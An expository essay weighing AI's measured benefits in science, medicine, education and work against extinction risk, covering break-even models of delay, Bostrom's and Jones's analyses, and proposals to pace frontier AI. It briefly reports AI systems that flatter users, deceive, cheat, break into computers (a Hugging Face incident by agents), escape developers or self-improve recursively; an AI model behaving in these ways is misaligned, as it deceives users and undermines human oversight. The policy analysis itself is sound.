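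Aaronson still expects practical value eventually, because mathematicians who understood the new ideas could use them elsewhere. There is precedent for this, since number theory had few uses outside mathematics until cryptographers built on it in the 1970s. But someone has to understand the ideas first, and when he wrote, people had understood almost none of the proofs. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards the Unique Games Conjecture for most of her career, found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without help from an AI model.

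In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems in many fields, but they object to AI companies using such problems as a benchmark, which they think harms both mathematics and the people who work in it. Part of their complaint is that a company gets publicity on the day it releases a proof, while everyone else benefits only later, when people understand the proof.

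### Proteins and drugs

The best example in biology is AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021. Proteins are chains that fold into complicated shapes, and AlphaFold 2 predicts the shape from the sequence of the chain. The shape largely determines what a protein does, and finding one by experiment can take months or years. In 2022 the company published predictions for more than 200 million proteins. Biologists had worked out about 200,000 shapes by experiment in the previous half-century. Two of AlphaFold's creators, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

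Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold: Five years of impact* (2025) reports more than three million users. It also cites an evaluation by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, which found that scientists who used AlphaFold submitted over 40 per cent more new experimental structures. Some of that difference may arise because productive laboratories adopt good tools early. Even so, few technologies have spread through a science so fast. But knowing a protein's shape is an early step towards a medicine, and a chemist can't tell from it whether blocking that protein will help a patient.

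AI has probably already saved lives by helping to identify an existing drug as a treatment for COVID. In February 2020 researchers at BenevolentAI, a British company, searched a large database of medical findings for medicines that might help against the disease, and suggested the arthritis drug baricitinib. RECOVERY later tested it in a trial of 8,156 patients in British hospitals. Within 28 days, 12 per cent of patients given baricitinib had died, against 14 per cent of those given only the usual care. Doctors might well have tried the drug anyway, since it suppresses inflammation and they were testing other drugs that do the same. Because baricitinib had already passed its safety trials, it could reach COVID patients within months.

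New molecules take much longer. A phase 1 trial tests mainly for safety, usually on a few dozen people. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a large group. Zasocitinib is the closest to approval of the drugs usually described as AI-designed. It is a pill for plaque psoriasis, a disease in which the immune system attacks the skin, and it blocks an enzyme called TYK2. The Japanese company Takeda has tested it on nearly 3,000 patients in phase 3. The US regulator, the FDA, should decide on it by mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

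Takeda also compared zasocitinib directly with deucravacitinib, an older drug that blocks the same enzyme. In *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data*, Stein Gold (2026) reports that 36.5 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9 per cent on deucravacitinib. This means that for every four or five patients who take the new drug instead of the old one, one more ends up with clear skin. Stein Gold, who led the trial, attributes the gap to how selectively zasocitinib targets TYK2 and how long it blocks a signal that drives the disease. Good design software ought to improve both qualities.

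Whether zasocitinib is an AI drug depends on the definition. The American company Nimbus designed it with software from another American company, Schrödinger. The software mostly simulates the physics of how a molecule binds to its target, and uses machine learning to extend the calculations to more candidates. Nimbus was working on an enzyme that other companies had already chosen as a target. The result is strong evidence that computers can help chemists make a better molecule once they know what it should do, but weaker evidence that AI can discover new targets.

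Insilico Medicine, a company based in Hong Kong and Massachusetts, used AI both to pick a new drug target and to design rentosertib, a molecule that blocks it. Rentosertib is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs that usually kills within a few years. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports a 12-week trial of the drug in 71 patients in China. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. That is encouraging, since existing drugs only slow the decline. But each of those two groups had fewer than 20 patients, and the margins of error overlap.

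Insilico took about 18 months to find the target and settle on a molecule, and it had its candidate early in 2021. Reaching phase 3, the largest trial, took about another five and a half years. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient in that trial had received the drug.

Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of AlphaFold, has also moved more slowly than its leaders hoped. Hassabis, who runs it, said in January 2025 that he hoped to have drugs in human trials by the end of that year. A year later he was aiming for the end of 2026. The company has not yet published results from any human trial.

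Some treatments have also clearly failed. BenevolentAI's eczema cream did no better than a placebo in a phase 2 trial. The American company Recursion dropped its treatment for a disease of the brain's blood vessels in 2025, after later results did not confirm the promising early scans from a trial of 62 people.

Judging the whole field requires a success rate. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues, 2024) compiles the trials that AI-focused companies had finished by the end of 2023.

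| Stage | AI-discovered drugs that succeeded | Usual rate for all drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 (mainly safety) | 21 of 24 (88%) | 40–65% |
| Phase 2 (signs of benefit) | 4 of 10 (40%) | 30–40% |

The first row suggests that AI helps chemists make molecules that the body tolerates. The second is less impressive, because most drugs fail in phase 2, usually because acting on the target does little to treat the disease. With only ten trials, the true phase 2 success rate could be anywhere from about 12 to 74 per cent. The companies also decided which candidates to test and when to stop, which makes the comparison less reliable. If both rates held and phase 3 went as usual, the share of drugs that get from first human test to approval would roughly double, from 5–10 per cent to 9–18 per cent. That would be a great achievement for the industry, though more than four in five candidates would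 still fail.

### Doctors and their patients

AI can also improve existing care, and some of the best trials test this use. One of the largest, the Swedish MASAI trial, included nearly 106,000 women who came for breast screening. Two radiologists normally read every scan. For half of the women, chosen at random, AI software rated the cancer risk first. One radiologist then read most of these scans and two read those with the highest risk, with suspicious areas marked by the software.

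Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* that radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, while the number of readings fell by 44 per cent. False alarms barely rose. Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so the researchers also waited two years to see how many women developed cancer between screenings. The final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, were 1.55 cases per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference is small enough to be chance, but the trial shows that radiologists can do much less reading without missing more cancers. Countries short of radiologists can benefit from this now. It is still unknown whether fewer women will die.

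General-purpose language models have also been tested in medical care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had an assistant, built on an OpenAI model, that checked their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who later reviewed a sample of the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors where clinicians had the assistant. OpenAI employees helped to run the study, which is a reason for some caution. Patients reported little difference. In the AI group, 3.8 per cent said they did not feel better afterwards, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, and that gap could be due to chance. Most people who visit a clinic recover even if the diagnosis is imperfect, so measuring the harm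 from these errors would require a far larger study or one that followed sicker patients.

### Education

Many pupils already use AI, but there is little evidence on its effects in schools. Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (2026) describes a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently.

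In an experiment at a Turkish high school, AI's effect on learning depended on how the chatbot was designed. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, divided nearly a thousand students into groups for mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48 per cent more practice problems than students with only their books. Those with a version that gave hints but withheld the answers did 127 per cent better than the books-only group. In a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17 per cent worse than the books-only group, while those who had used the hint version scored about the same as that group.

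The students with the tutor did more than twice as well in practice, yet the researchers found no gain in what they had learned. Models have improved greatly since, but a better model would not obviously fix this, because it would also make answers easier to copy. Some trials are more hopeful. *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone et al., 2025) found that Nigerian pupils who spent six weeks in an after-school programme with a chatbot and a teacher improved by about 0.3 standard deviations, a large gain for such a short course. But the comparison group had no extra lessons, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the AI from that of more teaching.

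### Programmers and other workers

The economic benefits of AI ought to appear first in programming. The models are very good at it, the work doesn't depend on slow biological experiments, and a company can distribute new software almost for free. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm whose managers had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed changes to the code) per person doubled, and the share that the firm later had to undo did not rise.

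This result is striking, but developers whose managers demand twice as many changes can meet the target partly by splitting their work into smaller pieces or making changes that nobody much needed. The new code may not have been worth writing, even though a low rate of reversals shows that it worked well enough to keep.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed the work all the way to users. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that AI raised coding activity in their data by up to 180 per cent, but software releases rose by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. The gap between coding and releases is about what the bottleneck formula would predict if writing code were a little over a third of the work of a release and people still planned, reviewed and tested at their old speed. The shortfall in downloads is harder to explain this way. It suggests that many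 of the additional releases are of little value to anyone, or that users have limited attention for new software.

Workers' own impressions are a poor substitute for such measurements. In early 2025 the research group METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 real tasks and randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, but believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is now mainly of historical interest, but the mistaken belief still matters because much of the evidence on AI at work comes from surveys.

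The best-known study outside programming is *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), which analysed 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company as it introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, agents resolved 15 per cent more problems an hour on average. New and less skilled agents gained much more, while the most experienced became hardly any faster.

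### The whole economy

Gains of 15 or 100 per cent in particular jobs should eventually show up in national figures, but so far they hardly have. In the United States, output per hour worked rose by 2 to 3 per cent in 2025. That is better than the average of about 1.5 per cent a year between 2007 and 2019, but close to the average since the Second World War. One good year can have many causes, including the business cycle, and economists can't yet say how much of the improvement came from AI.

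Most managers don't see an effect either. For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three. The survey predates the models of late 2026, and executives may not notice small gains, but they would probably notice if AI were already transforming most firms.

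Some of the benefit never appears in such figures, because people get it free or nearly free. Collis and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy*, asked Americans how much money they would want to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, which comes to roughly $97 billion a year when multiplied by 12 months and about 82 million users. This is a sensible way to value a free product, though people tend to ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Taken at face value, the sum is about 0.3 per cent of US GDP, which is a substantial gain from a product that was then two years old, but far less than a doubling of living standards.

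### Emissions

The promise that AI will help limit climate change is the hardest to check, because the emissions it would cut are mostly hypothetical, while those it adds can already be measured. *Energy and AI* (2025), by the International Energy Agency (IEA), is the most careful attempt to compare the two. Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, about 1.5 per cent of the world total, and generating it released about 180 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The agency expects those emissions to reach about 300 million tonnes by 2035, or 500 million if AI grows very fast. These figures cover all data centres, including those not used for AI.

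The IEA estimates that existing uses of AI could cut emissions by 1,400 million tonnes a year by 2035 if industries widely adopted them to run factories, buildings, vehicles and power grids more efficiently. That is about three to five times the expected emissions of data centres, so AI could do the climate much more good than harm even if adoption fell well short. Between a fifth and a little over a third of the estimated savings would be enough to offset the data centres' emissions.

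But the agency also finds that nothing currently ensures such adoption, and cheaper energy services tend to make people use more of them, which would cancel part of the saving. The emissions are already occurring, while the savings are an estimate based on what factory managers and grid operators might do.

### Why the large promises are still unmet

Amodei conceded much of this himself on 15 August 2026. In a post on X reported in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026), he said the best-founded complaint about the industry, including his own company, was that it had not yet kept its "big promises to benefit the world". He added that most people now regard the line about AI curing cancer as deceptive, and that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer".

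The admission came when Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares to the public, at a price that depended mainly on what its technology would do later. It did not make him more cautious about the future. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November he told investors that AI could cure cancer within a decade, and that doctors and Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called this timetable impossible. In *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back*, the psychologist Gary Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of the AI industry, compares the claims to those of Elizabeth Holmes, who went to prison for defrauding investors in her blood-testing company. His better argument is that cancer is many diseases, so no single breakthrough will end it.

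Amodei's defenders can fairly answer that it is too early to tell. The models that prove famous theorems are only months old, and a drug takes about ten years to develop. Zasocitinib and rentosertib are products of software from around 2020. No medicine designed by a 2026 model could have finished its trials by now, so the lack of cures is almost no evidence about what these models can do in biology.

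Delays don't explain AI's limited benefits in software or schools. Developers can release a program the day they finish it, yet most of the extra code has not led to extra releases. Students have had chatbots for four years, and the chatbots still don't reliably help them learn. Both problems will persist unless companies reorganise how they review and choose their work, and teachers change how students use the tools.

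In medicine the two explanations are easier to confuse. A three-year trial only delays a drug's benefit, but a drug that fails in phase 2 because its designers misunderstood the disease will never bring one, and AI has yet to show a clear advantage in avoiding such failures. Time therefore explains most of the missing cures so far, while bottlenecks explain most of the missing economic growth. The phase 2 results of drugs designed with the newest models will be the best early test of Amodei's forecast. If about 40 per cent of the drugs succeed, as before, faster design will mainly give doctors more candidates to test, and the progress he forecasts will take far longer than a decade.

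## What delay costs and the case for fast deployment

If AI is going to save lives, delaying it by a year means losing the people it would have saved in that year. Andreessen calls this "a form of murder", which is harsh, but the same reasoning is ordinary in medicine. Researchers sometimes stop a drug trial early because the drug plainly works and it would be wrong to keep giving half the patients a placebo. People who fear AI can accept this reasoning too, but they then have to compare the deaths a delay would allow with those it might prevent.

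### A break-even calculation

About 60 million people die each year. If AI would prevent half of those deaths, a one-year delay would mean 30 million more deaths, about 0.37 per cent of the 8.2 billion people alive. Extinction would kill all 8.2 billion. If only present lives count, and all of them count equally, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 0.37 percentage points, for example from 5 per cent to 4.6.

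For anyone who agrees with Hubinger that the risk is above 10 per cent, a year's delay would need to remove only about a twenty-seventh of the danger to be worthwhile. For someone who puts the whole risk at 0.1 per cent, no delay could reduce it enough. If nobody does useful safety work during the year, the delay loses 30 million lives without reducing the risk.

The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

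| What counts | Cost of a one-year delay | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Present lives, if AI halves deaths | 30 million lives | 0.37 points |
| Years of life, at 15 per death prevented and 40 per person lost to extinction | 450 million years | 0.14 points |
| Present lives, with a one-in-ten chance that AI halves deaths | 3 million lives | 0.04 points |
| Present lives and 100 billion future ones | 30 million lives | 0.03 points |

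The second row is lower because most people who die in an ordinary year are old, while extinction would also kill children. If AI stopped ageing altogether, the figure would go back up to about 0.37, because people who died during the delay and people killed in an extinction would lose the same very long life.

The third row is for readers who doubt the medical forecasts, and the record so far gives them some reason to. They might also doubt that slowing frontier research by a year would delay every benefit by a year. A hospital that hasn't yet adopted this year's models loses little if next year's come late. But delay could also do more harm than the medical forecasts suggest. If AI would remove other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that carry a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction each year, a year's delay adds a further 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk.

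### If future generations count

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered an extreme version of the case in the table's last row. He estimated how many people could live if humanity settled the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own and has roughly 10 trillion stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. If minds could be simulated on computers, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

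Bostrom concludes that safety should be the overriding priority for someone who wants as many good lives as possible, even though the argument so far seems to favour speed overwhelmingly. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any realistic delay would last for years or decades. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, then 1 per cent of its future is worth 10 million years. Such a person should therefore accept a delay of over 10 million years to cut existential risk by a single percentage point.

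Many people don't regard a person who never exists as a loss, and for them the conclusion doesn't follow. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a different objection. It supports faster AI because of what it could do for the billions of people now alive, and points out that people almost never judge decisions in other fields by their effects over billions of years, because nobody can predict those effects. That is a reasonable rule for most decisions, but extinction is an exception because its effect in a million years is easy to predict.

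Bostrom's argument favours whatever lowers the total risk, rather than delay as such, and that might sometimes mean moving faster. A pause that never ended could itself be an existential catastrophe, since humanity would permanently lose its prospects.

### If only people now alive count

In the 2003 paper, Bostrom noted that speed matters much more to someone who cares only about existing people, because those people must live long enough to benefit. Bostrom (2026) returns to that case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He compares AI development to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die too unless something changes.

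He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. People today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence stopped ageing, so that everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching then raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

where x is the probability that the launch kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97 per cent. Most of that startling figure comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be one in three.

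The real choice also includes waiting. Bostrom supposes that safety work reduces the risk at a steady rate, while people keep dying of other causes. The best time to wait is then

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the risk today and r is the rate at which it falls. The annual death rate is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after a successful one. If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting has no net benefit.

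Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a wait of about eight months for a starting risk of 20 per cent and about nine years for a starting risk of 50 per cent. If a 20 per cent risk falls by only a hundredth each year, the best choice is to launch immediately, because waiting reduces the risk so little. Long delays are worthwhile only when the risk is high and safety work moves at a moderate speed, fast enough to help but too slow to finish soon.

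One doubtful input is the death rate of 1/40 a year, which would mean about 200 million deaths a year, while Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million. The two differ because he gives everyone the same chance of dying each year, whereas most people with 40 years left will die towards the end of them. Far fewer people would therefore die during a short delay than his model implies. With the actual death rate, the eight-month wait becomes roughly a decade. The difference is smaller in his later versions, which also assume that life is much better after a successful launch, because waiting then also means less time enjoying that better life. But his general finding that the best delays are modest depends heavily on this simplification.

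Adding up years of life also has odd results. By the first formula, killing 96 people in every hundred would be worthwhile if the other four lived to 1,400. Bostrom doesn't endorse that. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and in later versions he gives extra years less weight the longer a life already is. This weighting makes the best delays longer, though he finds that it doesn't change the overall pattern.

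Bostrom's most useful version of the model divides the wait into two parts, before and after developers have a system capable enough to launch. Until then, safety researchers have to study weaker systems and guess. Afterwards they can test the real one, and Bostrom expects quick progress for weeks or months, slower progress for a year or so, and then diminishing returns. A pause is therefore most useful just after the system exists, and he usually finds that a few months to a few years is best. If developers can count on such a pause, it may even be better to hurry through the earlier stage. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds safety tests to the model, the best plan has no fixed launch date. Developers launch sooner if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing.

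Bostrom also argues that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally want an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. He thinks that giving priority to the worst off therefore favours moving faster, which is a fair challenge to well-paid professionals who call for patience.

Critics objected less to the mathematics than to how people would use it. On LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, a commenter under *Optimal timing for superintelligence* predicted that readers would remember the surgery metaphor and forget all the assumptions. The reply was that the paper doesn't offer a complete moral view and that its approach might be part of a better one. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom called the paper's accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and thinks AI has made him less likely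 to reach 65, so he isn't sacrificing his own interests for future generations by opposing it.

### How much risk is growth worth?

Bostrom's case depends on longer lives. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much danger people should accept to become richer. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. Society can use AI for as long as it likes and then stop for good.

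Another year of AI is worth having while

g / δ > v

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk and v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Here g/δ is 10. Jones takes v to be about 6 in the United States today, based on how much people pay to avoid small risks of death. So society should start using AI, but v rises as people get richer. A second car adds less to someone's life than the first did, while dying means losing more than before. At some point v reaches 10, and society should stop.

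When that happens depends on how fast the value of extra consumption falls. If each doubling of income adds the same amount of wellbeing, Jones's planner runs AI for 40 years, which makes everyone 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls faster (a curvature of 2 instead of 1, in economists' terms), the planner stops after four and a half years, when people are 57 per cent richer and the total risk is about 4 per cent. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, g/δ would be 5, and the planner would never start.

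Economists disagree about the right curvature, and moving from one of these plausible values to the other changes the policy from reckless to cautious. With the higher value, even infinite wealth would justify a one-off risk of at most one in seven, because there is a limit to how good money can make a year of life. Jones's planner accepts much more risk if AI also reduces deaths from disease, as Bostrom notes, because people would then be risking lives to save lives. So techno-optimists who want to justify large risks need the medical promises to come true and can't rely on growth alone.

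In Jones's simple model, waiting can't make AI safer. Houlden (2024), in a summary and extension of Jones's paper, added the option of pausing to improve safety, and in August 2025 reported an error in the code that searched for the best length of pause. The corrected code shows that pausing is best in some cases that the original results missed. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. These models help show which assumptions matter, but none of them can supply the probability of catastrophe, which affects the answer most.

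### Self-driving cars

The harm from delay is easier to measure for self-driving cars. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, compared letting the public use the cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 per cent safer. They tested each policy in hundreds of possible futures, which differed in how quickly the cars spread and improved. Allowing the cars earlier saved more lives in the long run in every future, and in many of them the difference was more than half a million American lives.

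The early cars contribute very little to that total. In a country with 40,000 road deaths a year, cars that are 10 per cent safer and do 5 per cent of the driving would save 200 lives a year. The large savings come decades later, because companies that start sooner also learn sooner, and more of their cars are on the road by the time the cars are very safe.

There is now good evidence that driverless cars can be much safer than human drivers. A study by Kusano and colleagues, published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, covers 56.7 million miles driven up to January 2025 by driverless taxis from Waymo, Google's sister company, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers used police reports to compare them with human drivers in the same areas, on similar roads and in similar vehicles. Waymo's cars had about 80 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone, and 85 per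 cent fewer that seriously injured or killed someone. The second figure is based on few crashes, so the true reduction could be between 39 and 99 per cent.

The researchers work for Waymo, although the company has to report its crashes to a federal agency. The cars mostly drove on city streets in mild climates. The human average includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so it isn't clear how much safer a robotaxi is than a sober driver in a new car. The study also covers too few miles to measure deaths separately. Americans have about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have fewer than one in the study's 56.7 million miles.

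Even with these limits, blocking cars like Waymo's would probably lead to more deaths. But Waymo built this record slowly. Its project began in 2009 and opened to the public without safety drivers in 2020. Cruise, its main rival, expanded quickly in San Francisco until October 2023, when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks, and in December 2024 its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business, which ended Cruise's chance to keep learning from deployment. Kalra and Groves knew that a public backlash could undo the gains from early release, but their comparison of lives saved assumes that it doesn't happen.

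The comparison between self-driving cars and advanced AI also has a limit. A bad self-driving car kills a few people at a time, and its maker can take the fleet off the road. Gains and losses average out over millions of miles, so a policy can be judged by its average result. That reasoning doesn't work for extinction, which can happen only once. The RAND argument is therefore strong for AI that reads breast scans or checks clinicians' notes, where regulators can count the errors and withdraw the product, but it does much less to justify building systems whose failures nobody could reverse.

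### Learning from use

Supporters of fast release also say that safety depends on it, because people find faults that no laboratory would think to look for. In April 2025 OpenAI updated the model behind ChatGPT, and over a weekend millions of users found that it had become absurdly flattering, even praising obviously bad plans. OpenAI's tests before release had looked good, and another six months of laboratory testing might not have revealed the problem. The company withdrew the update within days and changed how it tests for flattery.

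Learning from release works when failures are visible, do limited damage and leave the developer able to fix them. Researchers can also learn without a release. The break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test, and researchers learned a great deal from it about how AI agents behave in groups. They need capable models to study, but they don't always need those models to be widely deployed.

A related argument is that stopping now would lead to a more dangerous jump later. If AI companies stopped training larger models for two years while the world's supply of AI chips kept doubling every year, they could resume with four times as much computing power and better algorithms. Bostrom lists this problem, known as an overhang, among the ways a pause could backfire, and adds that society would have lost the chance to adapt to weaker systems in the meantime. The argument is sound if only training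 stops, but weaker if the pause also reduces investment in chips, which seems likely because companies buy them hoping to sell better models.

The argument that a pause might cause a sudden jump in AI progress also assumes that progress would otherwise be gradual. By late 2026 that was hard to take for granted, because AI systems were helping to build their successors, which could cause a sudden jump even without a pause.

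### The race with China

The argument from competition is that if the United States slows down and China doesn't, China gets the most powerful systems first, and the world is no safer. Leavy (2026) made this complaint in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, within days of Amodei's September essay. Bessent and Vance had already made similar arguments. Many American politicians find this argument decisive, because they could accept every argument for caution and still conclude that their country can't risk slowing down.

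Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but thinks that people who warn of a Chinese lead have asserted the danger without demonstrating it. They rarely say which capabilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, or how a slightly better model would produce military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also sees a contradiction in Amodei's version of the argument. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh those other factors, it isn't obvious that the United States would still control it. Winning the race protects Americans from a Chinese government with superior AI, but not from an AI system that escapes its American developers.

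The race limits how long one country can wait on its own. A country that is a year ahead can spend several months on safety and stay in front, but if it stops for three years it will fall behind. Slowing China would give the United States more time, so supporters of caution have a reason to want restrictions on chip exports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei backs three bills with that aim.

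The other solution is an agreement with China, which would need inspections because each side would gain by cheating. This is more plausible than it sounded in 2023. Amodei notes that the White House took steps in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though that falls far short of a joint limit on how fast AI is developed.

### The proposal to pace the frontier

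For years Amodei had argued that his company could make AI safer by staying at the front. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he gives two reasons for now also wanting to slow down. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI, which is called recursive self-improvement. The second is the break-in at Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents, with better skills and no better values, could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

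He is careful to say that pacing doesn't mean stopping research or training. It means that companies take enough time to make each generation of models safe, and that outsiders confirm they have done so. He proposes three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives a team from an independent organisation, such as METR, the same kind of access as its employees. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in a similar way. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
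2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI may advance without checks. They would need government help, because some of these agreements could be illegal.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, and take seriously the difficulty of checking that everyone complies.

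Amodei thinks the pause proposed by the Future of Life Institute in 2023 made little sense at the time, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with it. The models of that year couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Studying them to learn how to control later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 cheat, deceive and break into computers, so researchers can now study those failures directly. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if used well.

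Amodei's argument is close to Bostrom's advice to slow down near the harbour, and for the same reason. It is convenient for Amodei because it means his company was right to hurry until now, but it doesn't depend on his motives. If safety research is much more productive on capable models, a year of delay in 2026 removes more risk than a year in 2023 would have, with the same number of lives lost to the delay.

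In November Amodei turned the proposal into an outline for a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself. He still calls a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic also adopted its own speed limit, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

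By the break-even calculation, even a small reduction in extinction risk would justify these delays. If a 90-day wait held up every benefit of AI by 90 days, about 7.4 million lives would be lost, and the wait would have to cut extinction risk by 0.09 percentage points to break even. On the same assumption, Anthropic's 14-day wait would have to cut it by 0.014 percentage points. These numbers are probably too high, because the wait applies to using a model for AI research and doesn't stop a hospital or a drug company from using the same model immediately.

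In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies disclose how they use their computing power, that independent auditors check the figures, and that the companies then shift some of that power away from research on more capable models. In their illustration, such research falls from 64 per cent of a company's computing power to 19 per cent, while the share that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. People would have more AI to use today but wait longer for the next model. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping such research at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay runaway self-improvement by a year. Techno-optimists who want AI to cure diseases have less reason to oppose this kind of slowdown than a general ban, at least if current models are good enough to help.

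There is also a case for pacing that doesn't rely on fear of extinction. Technology writer Venkatesh Rao makes it to accelerationists in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026). His subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts a military saying that people who rush make mistakes and end up taking longer. Cruise is an example, and nuclear power may be another, since accidents did much to turn the public against it in several countries. If a serious accident would lead governments to ban frontier AI for ten years, a one-year slowdown saves time on average if it lowers the chance of that outcome by more than 10 percentage points. That is a demanding condition, but a delay of a few weeks could meet its own break-even point easily, since it would need a reduction of less than one percentage point.

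### Objections to pacing

Support for the idea spread quickly among the people who would have to carry it out. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already said that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer (quoted in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). The heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft joined Altman and Musk in backing Amodei (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*). Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips they all use, had spoken against slowing down two days before the essay came out.

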